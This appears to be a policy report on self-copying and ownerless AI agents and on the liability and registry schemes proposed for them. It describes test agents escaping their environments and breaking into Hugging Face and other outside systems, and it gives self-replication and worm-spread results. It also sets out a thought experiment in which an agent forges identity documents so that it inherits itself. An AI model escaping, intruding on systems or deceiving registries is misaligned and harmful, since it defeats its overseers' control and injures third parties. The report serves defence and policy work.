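These agents still depended on people for their income. Qu and colleagues found that most projects of this kind had a single source of revenue, typically a *meme coin*, a digital token whose price depends mainly on its popularity. Such an agent would lose its income if people stopped buying the coin or a trading platform stopped accepting it. Spore.fun is therefore better evidence that agents can produce successors than that they can fund themselves without human supporters.

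A developer can also keep some control through the wallets. If all the copies share one wallet with the developer, the developer can stop them from buying more computing by emptying it. If each copy has its own wallet and keeps all its earnings, the developer gives up the income and the control. Alternatively, each copy can pay the developer a share of its surplus as a tax. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer the shared wallet or the tax at first, because both make them money. The payments could help investigators trace the agent to a person.

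### The Hugging Face incident

An agent can act far outside its permissions and still be easy to switch off. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, reached the internet and entered the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Ball, no human knew about this or approved it. Common Dreams reported that the model broke into two outside companies.

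The agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. The agents did not copy them or try to obtain other computers, so OpenAI could have stopped the agents by shutting down its own machines. Ball therefore calls them rogue but not sovereign. For the same reason, they had not become an escaped process. But shutting agents down helps only after somebody notices the need for it, and these agents had already entered another company's systems.

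Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner left the connection open. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Both companies tested models without the extra safeguards they add to public versions, so the incidents do not show how often public versions would behave this way.

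### Early experiments on self-copying

To survive the loss of its host, a model needs a working copy on a computer that the host does not control. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divided self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, setting up a copy on another computer and keeping it running. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks. The models succeeded at many of the separate steps but did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. Those models are now several generations old.

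In May 2026, the research group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. Its agents had to break into a computer, install a working model there and have the new agent attack the next computer. Success rates varied widely:

| Model directing the attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-122B | 6% to 19% |

The newer Qwen model did better than the older one, though it is less than a quarter of the size, so size alone is a poor guide to which models can do this.

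Claude and GPT-5.4 installed a different model, which anyone could download, to carry on the task. They did not copy themselves, because their makers keep the weights private. The companies that run Claude and GPT-5.4 could have shut down the original agents but not the replacements.

The test made several steps easier than they would be outside a laboratory. Live in the Future points out that every target had both a flaw that a competent administrator would have fixed and a processor that could run a model. Palisade told the agents to replicate, and its software approved their commands automatically. The 81% therefore measures success against suitable, poorly defended machines, which a real agent would first have to find.

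Palisade also calculated a worst case in which one agent produces 13,000 replicas in 12 hours, with no defenders and an unlimited supply of vulnerable computers. The population would have to double about every 53 minutes. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts doubted that large models could spread so easily, because sending hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would attract attention.

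### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

Smaller models are easier to move and can run on weaker machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026), a study for Anthropic, examined whether such models could spread through poorly secured household devices. Zhou and Freeman tested the parts of this process separately.

The researchers first showed that cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across them, because no single box had enough memory for the whole model. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. The researchers had split and installed the model themselves, so this tested the hardware, not the model's ability to copy itself.

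Next, they tested whether a small model could set up another model on unfamiliar equipment. A model with 9 billion weights succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Ordinary malware can do this only on equipment its author planned for. When models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026).

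The test closest to real replication used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network closed off from the internet. The researchers placed an AI worm on one machine and told it to spread to the others. Among the models whose weights anyone can download, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese press report. Four successes in only five trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%.

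The smaller models completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that they called this a rough estimate. Matching GLM-5.2 in the simplified test would not mean that a small model could spread among real devices.

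### Did the test show self-replication?

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux software project, argued that the experiment showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. The target machines could be entered without logging in, the researchers' software launched the agents, and the agents' instructions were to spread. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo made similar objections.

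Kurtzer is right that the test left out most of the difficulty of breaking in. Zhou and Freeman accept this and treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Kurtzer's objection about instructions matters less for security than for predictions that models will escape without anyone asking them to. A criminal could give a model the same instructions, so the worm would be dangerous even if no model ever spread without being told to.

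GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, which is the strongest reason to doubt the word "self-replication". It ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it, and it directed the installation of a smaller model on each one. Shutting down that server would have stopped the spread. A complete replicator would need a model small enough to run on the devices and capable enough to direct the next copy. The TV boxes and GLM-5.2 each met one condition, but nothing in the study met both. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the researchers' conclusion: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

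### The removal race

Once a population of agents can copy itself, defenders have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator to double in a matter of days. Suppose the number doubles every four days. Without removals, it multiplies each day by:

2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19

If defenders remove a share *p* of the copies each day, the population shrinks only when:

1.19 × (1 − *p*) < 1, so *p* > 16%

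Small differences in the removal rate soon have large effects. Starting with 1,000 copies:

| Share removed each day | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | 181,000 |
| 10% | 7,700 |
| 16% | About 1,000 |
| 20% | 220 |
| 30% | 4 |

The threshold equals an average lifetime of just under six days per copy. If copies last longer than that, each produces on average more than one successor before defenders remove it, and the population grows.

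Sixteen percent a day is a demanding removal target for household devices. Conficker declined by only about 0.9% a week after its operators left. Removal also has to last. Mozi survives by infecting devices as fast as it loses them, so cleaning a device without fixing the flaw that let the malware in may achieve very little.

Defenders can also slow the spread. If owners fix half of the vulnerable devices and each copy then takes twice as long to find a new one, the doubling time rises to eight days and the removal threshold falls to about 8% a day. If the copies run out of devices they can infect, growth stops even without removals.

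The calculation treats all copies as equally easy to find. In practice, defenders would remove the obvious ones first, and the survivors would be harder to detect. An agent that can change its methods might also learn from removals, so a removal rate that works at first might not keep working.

### What defenders can cut off

Like any other process, a self-copying agent needs a machine, permission and money, but it can replace some of these if it loses them. Which of these is best to cut off depends on how the agent gets its computing power.

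| Support | Who can withdraw it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Cloud companies | The agent may already have copies with another company |
| Payment | Exchanges, token issuers and companies that accept cryptocurrency | An agent on stolen computers has no rent to pay |
| Model access | Companies that sell the use of their models | An agent with its own copy of the weights does not need them |
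| Vulnerable devices | Manufacturers, owners and internet providers | Millions of old devices may never receive a fix |

Agents that rent servers are the easiest to stop because they are customers of cloud companies. Qu and colleagues suggest that companies watch for unusual automated purchases of computing, add obstacles for fully automated customers, and require a person to confirm sensitive actions. These measures would also inconvenience companies whose agents rent servers for legitimate reasons. A cloud company could therefore ask new customers to name a responsible person only when they order a lot of computing.

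Payment is harder to block at its source because nobody can disable a basic cryptocurrency wallet. But an agent has to spend its money somewhere, and some model suppliers and cloud services that already accept cryptocurrency could refuse a wallet that investigators had linked to crime. The agent could then pay a different supplier, so refusals work better when many companies share information about these wallets.

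If a company cut off access to its model, every copy of an agent that depends on that access would immediately stop working, even if the copies run on servers in ten countries. This would not stop an agent that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own hardware. Companies cannot recall those weights, because people have already downloaded them.

Internet providers may be the most useful defenders against agents on household devices. A model's files take up gigabytes, and a TV box rarely has a reason to send that much data to another household's devices. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman recommend detecting these transfers and quarantining infected customers. This would slow the worm, but providers would have to act much faster than they did against Conficker. Manufacturers could help by giving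 each new device a strong password, and Britain already prohibits weak default passwords.

### Are self-sovereign agents inevitable?

Ball believes they are. An agent pursuing almost any long-term goal has a reason to protect its money, credentials and copies, because losing them would prevent it from reaching the goal. This does not require consciousness. The abilities involved also make agents useful to businesses, so companies will keep improving them. Better training might make one company's models less inclined to seek independence, but no one can impose that training on every developer.

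Some people may also release such agents deliberately. Ball has met people, some with substantial resources, who told him they intended to do so. Deliberate release is the strongest part of his case because it requires neither an accident nor a model with its own goals. Qu and colleagues add that laws will discourage responsible companies more than anonymous developers, who may act out of ideology or curiosity.

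The dispute is also about whether such agents could last and become numerous. A capable model costs money every hour it runs, whereas an ordinary computer worm costs almost nothing to run. Qu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, accept that this helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agents existed yet. But they argue that an agent needs to be profitable in only one narrow kind of work, and that falling computing costs will make more kinds profitable. Falling costs also help competitors, however, so customers may receive most of the benefit through lower prices.

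Crime could provide a higher income, and stolen devices would remove the need to pay rent. But cheap devices offer little computing power. The botnet Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. Stanciuc cites an estimate by Zhou and Freeman that a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would fit in five standard AI servers. Such a network could still do serious harm without AI by overwhelming a website with traffic.

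Ball is unsure how many self-sovereign agents there will be. He thinks working alone may be unprofitable and that few agents may do it, so he claims that their existence is inevitable but not that there will be many. Somebody will plausibly create at least one by deliberate release, and costs and removal rates will determine whether it multiplies. Ball opposes a complete ban because it could push lawful agents into crime, and would rather give agents lasting identifiers.

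One reader of his essay objected that AI companies use talk of inevitability to avoid responsibility for what they build. The objection has some merit, because the companies' choices affect how soon such agents appear and how capable they are. Delay would give manufacturers time to replace insecure devices and internet providers time to learn to spot a model's files in transit. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic recommends making such spread harder and preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

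## Who is liable when no owner can be found

Suppose the equipment agent that Alice left behind cancels a large order by mistake, and the supplier loses $50,000 on goods it can't resell. Alice's company still exists, so the supplier can sue it. The company might argue that the agent acted by itself, without being told to cancel anything, but that is no longer a defence in California.

### When the owner is known

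California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The bill's author, Maggy Krell, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

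AB 316 removes one defense, but it does not make anyone automatically liable. The supplier still has to prove its case, for instance by showing that the company carelessly kept the agent's keys active after Alice left. The company can still argue that the agent did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame.

Foreseeability will probably be disputed often, because agents do things their owners do not expect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that this unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. Published incidents show agents exceeding their instructions, so a company that deploys an agent should expect harm of that general kind, even if it could not predict the details. The paper also cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument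 that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

### When several companies' agents contribute

AB 316 is less useful when the harm comes from a combination of agents. In a blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes an agent from company X that passes work to an agent from company Y, which calls an agent from company Z. None of the three companies can blame the AI's autonomy, but each can blame the other two. Existing legal rules don't fit the situation well:

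- Product liability for components assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. Here, X's agent chose them while it was working.
- The rule that makes employers answer for their employees requires a principal who authorised the actions. Here, no person chose this combination of agents.
- Joint liability requires evidence of what each company contributed. Most systems keep no record of the instructions and data that agents pass to each other.

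Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity for each agent. The delegation tokens that companies already use could supply part of this record. She also wants legislators to decide how companies should share liability, and the choice matters most when one of them has disappeared. Suppose a customer loses $100,000 and a court finds companies X, Y and Z 50%, 30% and 20% at fault, but Z has closed and has no money. If each company pays only its own share, the customer recovers $80,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the customer can collect the full $100,000 from X or Y, which then bear Z's share between them.

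Joint and several liability gives X and Y a reason to check whom their agents work with. But it can be harsh on a small company that made a minor mistake alongside a larger firm that later went bankrupt. Srinivasan's other option is to presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible unless it shows otherwise. That gives the customer an obvious company to sue first, if anyone can identify the developer.

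None of these rules helps a victim who cannot find anyone to sue. AB 316 would be little help to Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, because the agent's operator contacted him only anonymously.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws over the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The owner of the agents involved was never in doubt. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part in an attack lasting roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

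The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

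An OpenAI spokesman said California's suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money, and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents and found that each defendant committed one violation per incident, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the orders and the loss of profits would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size. The case has just begun, and the state has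 not yet proved its allegations.

Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over similar incidents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders against the companies. Both suits could establish how carefully a known company must supervise its agents, but neither will settle who pays when an agent has no known owner.

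### Ownership by connection or capture

One way to deal with an ownerless agent is to give it a new owner. Property law already has two rules for choosing one, as Fagan argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026).

*Accession* gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is closely connected to, so a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Fagan imagines a company, Parent, whose AI agent secretly starts a separate business based on Parent's inventions. Fagan would give the business to Parent, because companies will invest less in useful agents if they can't keep what those agents produce. Parent could also be strictly liable for the agent's actions, meaning it would have to pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. The economist Tyler Cowen, by contrast, has suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent creates without instructions.

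The rule of *first possession* gives an unowned thing, such as a wild animal, to whoever captures it first. Fagan would apply it to agents that nobody can trace. Capture could require decrypted access to the agent's code, which is easy to verify.

The agent's location helps determine which rule applies. If an agent of unknown origin is running on a company's private server, which outsiders cannot reach, it almost certainly came from inside the company, so accession makes the company its owner. If the agent has moved to rented cloud servers, its connection to the servers' owner is much weaker. The cloud provider doesn't control the agent's code and has no special reason to improve it, so Fagan would let anyone compete to capture the agent.

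Capture would require a change in the law, since breaking into somebody's software is normally a crime. Such a change would be risky because an agent whose owner is dead can look exactly like one whose owner is inactive. A waiting period would reduce the risk. Fagan notes that a restaurant must keep a customer's forgotten wallet for some time before it can claim ownership, and the law could similarly require a captor to suspend the agent, publish a notice and wait for the owner to come forward. Capture would still be impossible for some software, such as the unchangeable contracts in *Van Loon v. Treasury*, which the court said nobody could own.

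### Bounties and owners who hide

Some agents would cost more to capture than they are worth. Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay a bounty to whoever takes control of such an agent or eliminates it. He sees no advantage in making the government the automatic owner, because legal title would not give the government control of the agent and could discourage others from trying to capture it.

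A race for a bounty wastes some effort. Suppose two equally skilled hunters must each spend $10,000 on the search, and only the winner gets paid. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so neither will expect to profit unless the bounty exceeds $20,000. The waste is smaller if a weaker hunter knows she will lose and stays out. A bounty could also tempt someone to release an agent in order to catch it, so the sponsor should investigate where the agent came from before paying.

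Some owners may make themselves untraceable on purpose. Fagan gives the example of a tax-filing service that runs without a visible owner and secretly sends its profits to one. It pays no tax, so it can undercut its competitors. If it harms a customer, it looks like an independent business that no one controls. Over time, services with known owners could lose customers to services without them.

The capture rule gives hidden owners a reason to come forward, since anyone else could lawfully take an agent they refuse to claim. But the owners who hide best have the least to fear from it. An owner could also have a friend capture the agent and then get it back, apparently cleared of past liability.

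### Should a captor pay for past harm?

Fagan wants a new owner who can bear the agent's liabilities and pay its taxes, but he does not distinguish harm done before capture from harm done after. The distinction affects whether anyone would want to capture the agent, for example if it is worth $60,000, capturing it costs $10,000 and its earlier victims have claims of $200,000.

| Rule for past harm | Captor's gain or loss | What victims receive |
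|---|---|---|
| The captor inherits all claims | A loss of $150,000, so nobody captures the agent | Nothing |
| The captor inherits no claims | A gain of $50,000 | Nothing |
| Victims share the agent's value, after the captor's costs and a $15,000 reward | A gain of $15,000 | $35,000 |

The figures are invented, but they show why making the captor pay for everything would leave victims with nothing and the agent still running. Sharing the agent's value between the captor and the victims is better for both, although most claims still go unpaid. If the agent is worth less than the cost of capturing it, a bounty has to make up the difference.

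The captor should be fully liable for any harm after the capture, because she can then supervise the agent or shut it down. The former owner, if anyone finds him, should remain liable for the earlier harm. A captor who was working with him should inherit all the claims, or owners could escape them by arranging a capture. Courts have dealt with similar schemes, and Fagan notes that they can hold an old business liable for its successor's acts, especially when the successor helps it evade liability.

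### An heir for every agent

It would be simpler to choose the next owner before the current one disappears. ERC-42424, the fictional standard that Hu and Fangting date to 2035, requires every AI agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. Hu and Fangting tested the idea as a game in which one side writes rules and the other attacks them, using AI language models to help play both sides:

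1. **Rule:** Whoever holds an agent's secret key owns it. The agent pays its own costs and sends the owner what is left.
2. **Attack:** The owner dies. Her key still works, and the agent carries on. An heir complains, "My father is dead and his agent has not noticed."
3. **Rule:** Every agent must have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not, verified people vote on a new owner. If too few vote, the agent becomes common property.
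4. **Attack:** Thieves forge a living owner's death certificate and take her agents. Others hide a death so that they can keep using the dead owner's keys. Because a death now transfers valuable property automatically, somebody may even have a reason to kill the owner.
5. **Rule:** Several independent witnesses must confirm each death and lose money if they lie. Transfers are slow enough for a living owner to object. Stricter identity checks confirm that owners and heirs are human.
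6. **Attack:** An agent buys false identity documents and hires people to pass the biometric checks. It then names the invented person as its heir. When its real owner dies, the agent inherits itself, and the records show a verified human owner.

The game ends there because the only answer is a stricter identity check, which a more capable agent might also defeat. The game is a thought experiment, so it shows ways the rules could fail but not how likely those failures are. The final attack needs an agent that seeks independence and can deceive the registry. Ignoring the standard is much easier, since nobody can force an agent on an open blockchain to comply.

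Naming an heir could still help honest owners who want a successor. ERC-7878, an Ethereum proposal, lets the owner of digital tokens record a will and appoint executors. After the executors announce the owner's death and a waiting period passes, the heir receives the tokens. An agent is harder to bequeath because it keeps trading during the wait, when nobody is responsible for it. Pausing the agent until the heir accepts would avoid this, if its code allows that.

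Hu and Fangting leave open whether an heir may refuse the agent. An heir who had to pay all the agent's debts would often refuse, for the same reason that a captor would stay away. Capping the heir's liability for past harm at the value of the agent would make accepting safer. A company can handle succession more simply by naming a deputy for each agent and giving the deputy the necessary access before the owner leaves.

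### Registering agents

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would use a registry to link each AI system to at least one legal person (a human being or an organisation). Legal documents that software can read would set out what an agent may do, and the system would check the agent's actions against them as it works. They argue that existing login methods can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority.

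AULA includes what Blycha and colleagues call a legal kill switch, which is a way to withdraw an agent's authority. A registry could also make each entry work like a lease, so that an agent lost its authority when its credential expired or it failed to check in. Suppose Alice's company closes and each entry lasts 24 hours. If the registry does not renew entries for closed companies, the agent loses its authority within a day. As with other leases, this works only if the agent cannot renew its own entry.

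Loss of authority does not stop the program. The registry works only if suppliers, banks and websites refuse to deal with unregistered agents, as Blycha and colleagues recommend. They list participants outside the system as a limitation and testing it in practice as an open question. An agent that earns its money from other unregistered agents or from crime could ignore the registry.

Under AULA, every registered agent needs a legal person behind it. Dean Ball, in his essay for Hyperdimensional, proposes registering agents without one as well. Each agent would get a permanent identifier, comparable to a US Social Security number, and agents that work for people would also carry a link to their users. Agents without owners could trade as long as they obeyed the law, while criminal ones would go on a blacklist and lose access to their money. Ball thinks this would give ownerless agents a reason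 to choose honest work.

He would still restrict what ownerless agents can do. For example, they might not be allowed to buy houses or operate bulldozers without a responsible person. People could keep posting anonymously on social media, but nobody could anonymously rent large amounts of computing power.

A blacklisted agent could start a copy of itself and register it under a new number. Ball therefore considers tying identifiers to the underlying AI model, so that crimes by some agents could lead to a ban on every ownerless agent using the same model. That would be harder to evade, but it would punish agents, and the people who rely on them, for crimes they had no part in.

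An identifier also doesn't guarantee that victims receive any money. If an agent with no owner causes $100,000 of harm and holds $2,000, its victims can recover at most $2,000 from it. Ball's plan would therefore work better if ownerless agents had to show that they could pay for harm before they were allowed to trade.

### Suing the agent itself

Freezing an agent's money is easier to justify if the law treats the agent as something that can owe a debt. Leibo and colleagues propose a limited form of legal personhood for this purpose. They draw on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If the owner doesn't appear and pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to compensate the victims. In the same way, a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

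Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate. An agent could have a duty to pay for harm without having a right to vote, just as a company can owe money but cannot marry. Lawmakers could impose that duty without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

An agent is harder to arrest than a ship because it can leave copies elsewhere and move its money in seconds. A court also can't empty a cryptocurrency wallet without the key. Arrest would work best when an agent keeps its money with an exchange that obeys court orders.

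The main objection to giving agents legal status is that people would use it to escape their own responsibility. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the physician and bioethicist Adam Schiavi calls this "responsibility laundering". He would require a publicly named person to authorise each agent's tasks and limits. That person could stop the agent at any time and would remain answerable even if the agent exceeded those limits. This is a good rule for new agents, but it does not cover what happens when the named person dies.

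Fagan also warns that an agent with legal personhood could create untraceable agents of its own, let them do the risky work and secretly collect their earnings. Investigators would then have to trace those agents to the one that created them, just as they now have to trace agents to people.

Lawmakers could reduce the risk of owners laundering liability through agents by letting victims claim against an agent only for what its owner doesn't pay. An owner who came to light later would still owe the full amount. This would remove most of the benefit of hiding behind the agent, except for owners who are confident nobody will find them.

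An agent might also gain a legal identity without new law. Fagan describes a scheme in which someone forms a limited liability company, commits it to following a program's decisions and then resigns as its last member. The model law that many US states draw on dissolves a company after 90 days without members, but Fagan thinks the founder may be able to opt out of that rule. New York allows 180 days or whatever period the company's agreement sets. It is uncertain whether courts would accept the scheme. Legislators could prevent it by making dissolution mandatory.

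### What oil wells show about bonds

Victims are more likely to receive compensation if the owner sets money aside before disappearing. A *bond* is a financial guarantee that a company gives in advance and loses if it doesn't meet its obligations. A company that drills for oil and gas on US federal land has to provide one so that the government can plug the wells and restore the land if the company doesn't. The government calls a well orphaned when its operator hasn't cleaned it up, no other liable party exists, and the bond is too small to cover the work.

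*Oil and Gas* (2019), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that bonds averaged $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly less than ten years earlier. According to Petroleum News, GAO put the cleanup cost at $20,000 for a low-cost well and $145,000 for a high-cost one. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* puts the average cleanup cost at $71,000.

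| Cost of cleaning up one well | Share that the average bond would cover |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | 11% |
| $71,000 | 3% |
| $145,000 | 1.5% |

GAO concluded that 84% of the bonds for oil and gas wells overseen by the Bureau of Land Management were probably too small to pay for cleaning up all the wells they covered. Those bonds covered 99.5% of the wells, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Reform Federal Oil and Gas Bonding*. The bureau identified 89 new orphaned wells in less than two years. Its offices estimated the potential cost of orphaned wells, and of inactive wells at risk of being orphaned, at about $46 million.

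Most companies posted only the minimum bond required by law, which the government had not raised since the 1950s and 1960s. The minimum did not depend on the number or depth of the wells. A company could cover all its federal wells nationwide with a single $150,000 bond, so a company with 100 wells had to guarantee only $1,500 per well. A small bond also gives a company little reason to clean up, because losing the bond costs less than doing the work.

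The government raised the minimum bonds in 2024, to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for all of a company's wells in one state. The Bureau of Land Management's *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases* later gave companies until June 2027 to meet the statewide minimum, and the bureau's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposes a return to the old amounts. The public had until 24 August to comment. Even if a bond starts out large enough, later governments may reduce it or let inflation erode its value.

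### A bond for agents

A bond for an AI agent would have to pay for several kinds of work after its owner disappears:

- finding and stopping the agent, its copies and any sub-agents
- revoking its credentials and warning the people and companies it deals with
- keeping its web addresses and other names away from strangers, possibly for years
- compensating people it has harmed.

The size of the bond should depend on how many agents it covers and what they can do. If one $10,000 bond covers an orchestrator and 84 descendants, it provides only about $118 for each. An agent that reads public web pages needs a smaller bond than one that can spend $100,000 a day. Someone other than the agent should hold the money so that the agent can't spend it. The owner should get it back only after showing that the agent has stopped and its credentials no longer work.

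Clean-up costs may be fairly predictable, but the harm an agent could do is not. Suppose that out of 1,000 agents, 20 become orphans that cost $5,000 each to clean up, and one causes $1 million of harm. A bond large enough for the worst case would tie up $1 million for every agent. Insurance could instead spread that loss across all 1,000 owners for $1,000 each, before the insurer's costs and profit. Each owner could also deposit $5,000 for clean-up and get it back after shutting the agent down properly, which would give them a reason to do so.

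An orphaned agent may lose its insurance because its owner has died or closed the company and stopped paying. The policy should therefore continue for a fixed period after the last payment, and the insurer should notify whoever can suspend the agent's credentials. Insurers would also need reliable records to set prices and investigate claims. Blycha and colleagues warn that if the law makes companies strictly liable before they have practical ways to manage and insure the risk, the potential cost could deter them from using agents at all.

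Bonds and insurance do not cover an agent whose owner never bought them. Cloud companies could demand proof of cover before renting out large amounts of computing power, but this would not stop agents that run on stolen devices. A fee on registered agents could pay the remaining costs, including bounties and compensation for victims. GAO suggested that oil well operators pay a similar fee towards cleaning up orphaned wells, but Congress had not adopted the idea by February 2026. The fee would make careful owners pay for damage by careless or anonymous ones, but without it the cost would fall on victims or taxpayers.
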